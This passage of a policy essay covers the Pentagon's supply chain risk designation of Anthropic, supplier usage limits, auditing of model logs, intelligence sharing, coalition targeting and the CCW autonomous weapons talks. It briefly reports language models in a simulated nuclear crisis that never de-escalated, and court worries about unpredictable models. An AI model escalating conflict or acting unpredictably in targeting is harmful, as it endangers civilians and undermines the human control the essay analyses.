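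On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the term.

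This is good evidence that the refusal started the dispute. It doesn't explain why Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Both courts may be partly right. Anthropic may have lost its contract because of the refusal and been punished more harshly because of the publicity.

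In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. At the hearing in May, she had called the action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority's reading of the law, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested that it had other threats in mind.

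On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, thinks the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

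For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the president's wider ban or the boycott. Other agencies have continued to deal with Anthropic, and news reports in April said the NSA had begun to use the company's Mythos model.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms allow "all lawful purposes" but bar the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each shot. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

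In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That was a competitor's view, and OpenAI did get some things that Anthropic lacked. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and with cleared staff involved. It also said that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. If so, the contract would preserve those limits even if the Pentagon later weakened its directive.

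Other companies reportedly accepted similar or looser terms. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly included language against mass domestic surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

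A supplier can enforce its terms after a customer has started using its services, as Microsoft did in 2025. In August the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

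Microsoft did not discover this itself. In May 2025 it announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Its later review examined business records, such as how much storage the unit used, without opening the customer's files. The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data soon after the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

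### Whether a supplier should set limits

The strongest argument against supplier limits is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in the appeal, argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The court's majority took a similar view, concluding that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

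Some evidence supports the practical side of this concern. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer cannot wait for the company to answer if missiles are two minutes away. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage in which the majority worried about models that shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

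But the Pentagon could decline to sign a contract containing Anthropic's two limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so the limits did not give Anthropic control over the military. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the appeal, so the argument about military needs did not persuade everyone with military experience.

The judges' doubts about AI also support Anthropic's caution. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". Unpredictability is as good a reason to keep the model from choosing whom to kill as it is for the Pentagon to distrust a supplier's model.

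The case for contract limits is strongest where the law does not yet address a practice. The government says it may buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and no statute specifically prevents it from analyzing them with an LLM. Patel notes that the government does not regard buying such records, or collecting Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, as mass domestic surveillance. Until Congress decides whether to permit LLM analysis of purchased records, a supplier's refusal may be the only restriction on it.

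A supplier's limit is still a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans but left the Pentagon free to analyse foreigners' communications in bulk. A company can also drop a limit when it needs the money. If five suppliers can do the same job and four accept any lawful use, the fifth's refusal changes very little because the government can easily use the others. If only one supplier can do it, its refusal could stop a policy that voters had chosen, which is too much power for a private company to hold.

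The most reasonable position is that suppliers may refuse and the government may then buy from somebody else. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. Letting a government also destroy a supplier's other business for refusing is dangerous, because engineers who know where a model fails would then have good reason to keep quiet.

### Who could find a breach

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits, Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts officials type into it, change it or shut it down. The version built for national security users includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block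 anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic would therefore depend on the Pentagon to report its own breach, on a contractor to notice one, or on someone to leak it. A contractor that runs the system might see how heavily officials use it without being allowed to read their questions. An employee with a clearance could report a suspected breach to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but could go to prison for giving the classified details to the company.

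The Pentagon's inspector general could get the records. But inspectors normally look for violations of law, policy and public contracts, and the contract might define the limit too vaguely to enforce. If an analyst used Claude to search purchased location data for everyone who attended three protests, and it returned 4,000 names, Anthropic might call this mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could answer that it was a lawful search of commercial data for foreign agents. The complete log would show an inspector what happened, but the inspector would still need a definition of mass surveillance to decide whether the search broke the contract.

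OpenAI's arrangement allows more checking, because a supplier that runs its model in the cloud with security-cleared staff may be able to see misuse. How much those staff can examine is not public. They also work for a company that wants to keep its contract, and secrecy law would prevent them from telling customers or the press what they found.

A better contract would define the forbidden uses with examples and give the logs to an independent auditor with a security clearance. The risk scores would make the auditor's job manageable. If officials typed a million prompts a month and the monitor gave one in a thousand a high score, the auditor would have 1,000 to read, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. The auditor should also read a random sample of the rest, since the monitor would miss some breaches. The auditor could then tell the supplier and the congressional committees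 whether a breach had occurred without revealing the operation. The Pentagon would have to agree to these terms before signing, and it has less reason to do so while other suppliers do not ask for them.

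## Where national rules need international agreement

A government can fix most of the problems described without other countries' agreement. The UK can plant errors to test its analysts, and Congress can require a warrant to search intelligence data for information about Americans. Agreement is needed when data or operations cross borders, when restraint achieves little unless rivals also show it, or when a limit works only if someone can check what happens abroad. Intelligence sharing and joint operations therefore need agreements, and autonomous weapons probably do, but rules on how long an officer gets to review a proposed target mostly do not.

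### Intelligence from partners

The United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, have shared signals intelligence for about seventy years. European services also exchange information with them and with each other.

Suppose a European security service wants to know who organised several protests that ended in arson. The law bars it from searching a whole city's phone locations without a suspect. A partner service outside Europe, whose privacy rules protect only people in its own country, has bought those locations from a broker. The partner's software finds 40 phones that were near every protest, works out who owns them and sends the names. The European service now has the results of a search it could not lawfully have run. It might also hold messages lawfully but be barred from analysing them with an LLM. It could send those to the partner and ask for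 a summary.

Whether an agency can legally receive intelligence from a foreign partner often depends on whether the agency asked for it. British agencies generally need a warrant before they ask a foreign partner to intercept the communications of someone in Britain. Executive Order 12333 forbids American agencies from asking others to do what the order prohibits. Neither rule would clearly stop a partner from volunteering the 40 names. The British rule also covers only interception, and this partner bought its data.

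AI widens these gaps because partners can share conclusions drawn from messages instead of the messages themselves. They can also share a model trained on messages that the recipient could not lawfully have held. A partner may send a list of names without stating the threshold used to select them. If the partner expects a quarter of the names to be wrong, the European service needs to know that before its officers visit 40 homes, because about ten of those visits would be mistakes.

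False information can do terrible harm once a foreign partner has it. In 2002 American officials sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer changing planes in New York, to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found in 2006 that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information, including a description of Arar as an Islamic extremist with suspected links to al-Qaeda. People made those mistakes without software, but the case shows why a correction at home isn't enough. Canada could amend its own file, but it had no control over the copies abroad.

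In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights set conditions for sending intercepted material to other countries. National law must make clear when an agency may do so. The agency must make sure the recipient can store the material securely and restrict its disclosure to others. Material that needs special confidentiality, such as a journalist's messages, requires stronger safeguards. An independent body must be able to supervise transfers. Requests for material from abroad also need a legal basis, and the law must prevent an agency from using them to evade its own legal limits.

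The court found that the UK's rules on receiving intelligence met this standard. In a Swedish case decided the same day, it found a violation partly because Swedish law did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending material to partners. The conditions are fairly mild, since the recipient does not have to protect the data as well as the sender does or give an assurance before each transfer. The court was considering intercepted communications, so judges would have to extend its reasoning to cover 40 names that software had derived from purchased data.

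### Secrets that overseers cannot see

Under the originator-control rule, a service that receives intelligence needs the sender's permission to pass it to anyone else. The rule protects sources, and partners would share much less without it. But some agencies also apply it to their own overseers. An inspector who asked why officers had visited those 40 homes might see the names but be unable to find out where they came from.

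After Edward Snowden's leaks, German members of parliament investigated cooperation with the NSA and asked for a list of search terms that the NSA had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service. The government refused, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. A former judge chosen by the government examined the list instead. In its 2020 ruling on surveillance of foreigners abroad, the same court told legislators to make sure that originator control, a supplier's right to decide who sees the intelligence it shares, does not obstruct independent oversight. Governments can do this by stating in their sharing agreements that an overseer with security clearance counts as part of the receiving service.

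National oversight bodies have begun to work together. The Five Eyes countries' oversight bodies meet in a joint council to compare methods. In 2018, oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland issued a joint statement after each had examined how its own country's intelligence service exchanged data on suspected foreign fighters. They could discuss their methods, but secrecy laws prevented them from sharing their findings with one another.

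With the 40 names, one inspector could therefore see what the European service did with the list and another could see the model that produced it, but nobody could see both. It would help a great deal if the two inspectors could exchange the threshold, the measured error rate and any names that either service had since cleared. They would not need each other's files to fix the problem.

### Joint operations

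Allies fighting together share targets as well as intelligence reports. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so officers from countries with different rules may now use the same system.

Suppose one country requires evidence independent of the software for every target, and its ally does not. They review 100 proposed targets, and the stricter country's officer rejects 12. Coalitions commonly give each member a "red card", the right to keep its own forces out of a strike. The officer can use it to stop her country's aircraft from bombing those 12 buildings, but the ally can still bomb them, perhaps using her country's surveillance video.

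The Dutch air force had a related problem in June 2015, before current AI existed, when one of its aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosion killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on its partners' information. A government would find it even harder to question a target from a partner's AI model, unless it could see the data the model had used.

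A state breaks international law if it knowingly helps another state do something that would be unlawful for both of them. This is the main rule on helping other states, and it appears in Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The International Court of Justice has treated the rule as customary law, so it binds states that never signed a treaty on the subject.

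The stricter country would not be responsible for every mistake its ally made with its video. If the ally took feasible precautions and made an honest error, there may be no unlawful act to assist. The stricter country is in a much worse legal position if it knew that one of the buildings was a school and kept supplying the video. Lawyers disagree about cases in between, such as when a country knows that its ally approves targets in 20 seconds but knows nothing about a particular strike. Some think the helper must also intend to assist the unlawful act. Because responsibility may depend on what a country knew, governments have a reason not to ask how long their allies' reviews take.

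Courts have been reluctant to intervene. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from Yemenis about American drone strikes that relied on Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. The court accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if there was a sufficient connection with Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations, but held that the case did not meet those conditions.

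A country can attach conditions to the help it gives an ally without waiting for a court or a treaty. It could supply video only for targets backed by an independent source, and require the ally to hand over the log after each strike. A small country may fear that a larger ally will respond by no longer sharing intelligence, but that threat would be weaker if several European countries set the same conditions.

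### The talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, where one state's restraint may be of little use if its enemies show none, have come closest to producing binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members set up an expert group in 2016. In 2023 they instructed it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore discuss what rules might contain but not whether they would be binding.

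On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on its elements. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

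The change could matter for software that analyses intelligence. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not functionally integrated with it. The new wording could cover much looser networks, in which one sensor films a truck, a separate program decides it is a target and whichever weapon is nearest attacks it. Sari suggests states might then have to review the program under Article 36, as if it were part of a weapon. The group's chair, however, said the new wording meant the same as the old.

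On either reading, the definition, like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, leaves out systems such as Lavender. It also leaves out all intelligence work that supports arrests.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft but recommended stricter limits. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under these limits, an autonomous weapon could not attack the warehouse in the earlier example, which would be military only because of what fighters had stored there, though an officer using Maven still could.

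### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, the diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Lex International, which publishes Løvold's articles, campaigns for a treaty.

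Halfway through the UN arms conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign reported its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governed the technology. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

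The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

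The final mandate requires the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and leaves the instrument's legal status to be decided afterwards. The conference's Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Lex International founder Beatrice Fihn as saying it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

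Both descriptions are partly true. States had spent years discussing elements of an instrument without committing to write one, and now they have a date for it. But any member can still insist in 2028 that the result be voluntary. The text may also get weaker before then. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that September's report did not fully reflect the progress made, but that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

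### Voluntary rules for military AI

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show more support. On 29 October, its committee on disarmament voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and each state that voted for "an instrument" could have had a different one in mind. In December 2024 the Assembly had passed a broader resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to it.

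The most detailed text on decision support is the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have joined, but not Russia or China. The declaration expressly covers decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence data. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life, train staff to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch systems off. These commitments are close to the conditions for effective human review. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether these states comply.

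Support for voluntary rules has since weakened. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse them, although the United States had supported the text from the previous summit in 2024.

| Text | Support | Legal force | Does it cover decision support and intelligence? |
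|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's elements, September 2026 | Consensus | None unless states turn them into a protocol | At most, software linked to a weapon that can attack by itself |
| General Assembly committee's call for negotiations, October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Recommendation | No |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Large majority | Recommendation | Military uses in general |
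| US-led declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Voluntary | Yes, both |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | 35 states | Voluntary | Military uses in general |

The texts that cover the most software are therefore voluntary, and the one that might become law covers very little decision-support software. None of them regulates AI use by police or domestic security services, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty lets states exempt national security work.

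### UN counterterrorism programmes

In counterterrorism, the UN has done more to spread the collection of data than to limit what governments do with it. In 2017 the Security Council required every state to develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger name records. The UN's travel programme, launched in 2019, helps governments do this and offers them software called goTravel, which grew out of a Dutch system.

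There is now a debate over adding AI to the programme. AI could help a country with few analysts. If 10 million passengers a year fly to a country and its software flags 0.59 per cent of them, the EU's rate in 2019, staff have 59,000 flags to review. At ten minutes each, that takes almost 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. A model that halved the false alarms would remove nearly half of that work and spare tens of thousands of travellers a check.

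The main objection is that the software would go to governments that no court like the CJEU restrains. In the EU, staff must review each match, and criteria may not discriminate. Elsewhere, officials could use the same software to watch for opposition politicians or passengers who had attended a human rights conference. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's expert on counterterrorism and human rights, warned in 2023 about supplying travel-data systems to states without adequate protections. Abuse would be harder to prove if officials used a model's score instead of a written criterion, because they would not have to record whom the government was looking for.

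The UN could reduce this risk without a treaty because it decides who gets the software. It could reserve any AI functions for states that have a data protection law and an independent overseer, and switch them off for states that stopped publishing how many flags their reviewers rejected. Some governments would buy a commercial product instead, but they would lose the UN's free support and its endorsement.

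The UN General Assembly's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, adopted in 2006 and reviewed every few years, is the obvious place to set conditions for governments' own use of AI. Earlier reviews mentioned AI mainly as something terrorists might misuse. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 review set any such conditions. Like the Assembly's other resolutions, the strategy is not legally binding.

### Checking software in another country

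Arms inspectors can count missiles, and the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. Inspectors could not count autonomous drones in the same way, because a software update could remove the need for an operator's approval before an attack without changing how the drone looks.

Outsiders could still check some things. A state could show them its written rules and legal reviews, or let them watch an exercise in which officers review false targets. It could also make later changes to its targeting log detectable without revealing the log. Each night, the army would run the log through a function that turns any file into a short code, and deposit the code with a neutral body. Changing a single entry would produce a different code. If investigators obtained the log after a disputed strike, they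 could tell whether anyone had edited it since the code was deposited. They could not tell from the code whether the army had left a strike out from the start, but they could look for omissions by comparing the entries with craters in satellite images.

States have serious reasons to resist even this, so a state that refuses inspection is not necessarily cheating. An enemy who learned how a model recognises trucks would know how to disguise them. Logs can reveal an informant, an ally's satellite or a supplier's trade secrets.

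The Minab strike shows how little outsiders can now establish. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, said in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the school as a target. No public evidence has confirmed this. Even American lawmakers have struggled to get the Pentagon's findings, and a foreign inspector would have far less power to do so.

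### Whether rules would restrain only democracies

Sceptics argue that courts, parliament and the press would hold a democracy to a treaty by exposing violations, while an authoritarian rival could sign and cheat. The 1972 ban on biological weapons supports their argument, since it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. Küsters and Conradie favour stronger human control but accept part of the argument. They think limits that only Western states observe would burden those states without bringing the humanitarian benefits that would justify the burden, unless the limits come with international commitments that others can verify. Ukraine, which trains targeting models on battlefield data, is unlikely to accept a limit that Russia ignores.

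Evidence from the ban on anti-personnel mines is more mixed. Its supporters negotiated it outside the weapons convention in 1997, after the convention had produced only partial restrictions. More than 160 states joined, and the use and production of mines fell sharply even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

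Whether a national rule needs international agreement depends on what it limits. If two swarms of drones meet and only one has to wait for a person to approve each shot, the side that waits will probably lose, so both sides need to accept a rule requiring approval. Agreement is less necessary for rules on checking targets before a planned strike, because an army that bombs a school by mistake wastes a weapon and gains nothing, however carelessly its enemy checks targets. The law of armed conflict also protects civilians whether or not the enemy obeys it. The case for requiring agreement is weaker still for surveillance at home, since Russia's treatment of its own citizens gives MI5 no reason to profile people in Birmingham.

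Rivals can also agree when they fear the same accident. Küsters and Conradie cite a simulated nuclear crisis in which three now-superseded language models never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check that the other complies, but cheating would gain them little because a launch caused by a software error would endanger both.

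After the result in Geneva, some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the convention. States that want a treaty could write one by majority vote, as supporters of the mine ban did. It would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel. But many likely members already share intelligence and fight alongside one another. They could use the treaty to set common standards for AI-proposed targets and for helping allies that have not joined.
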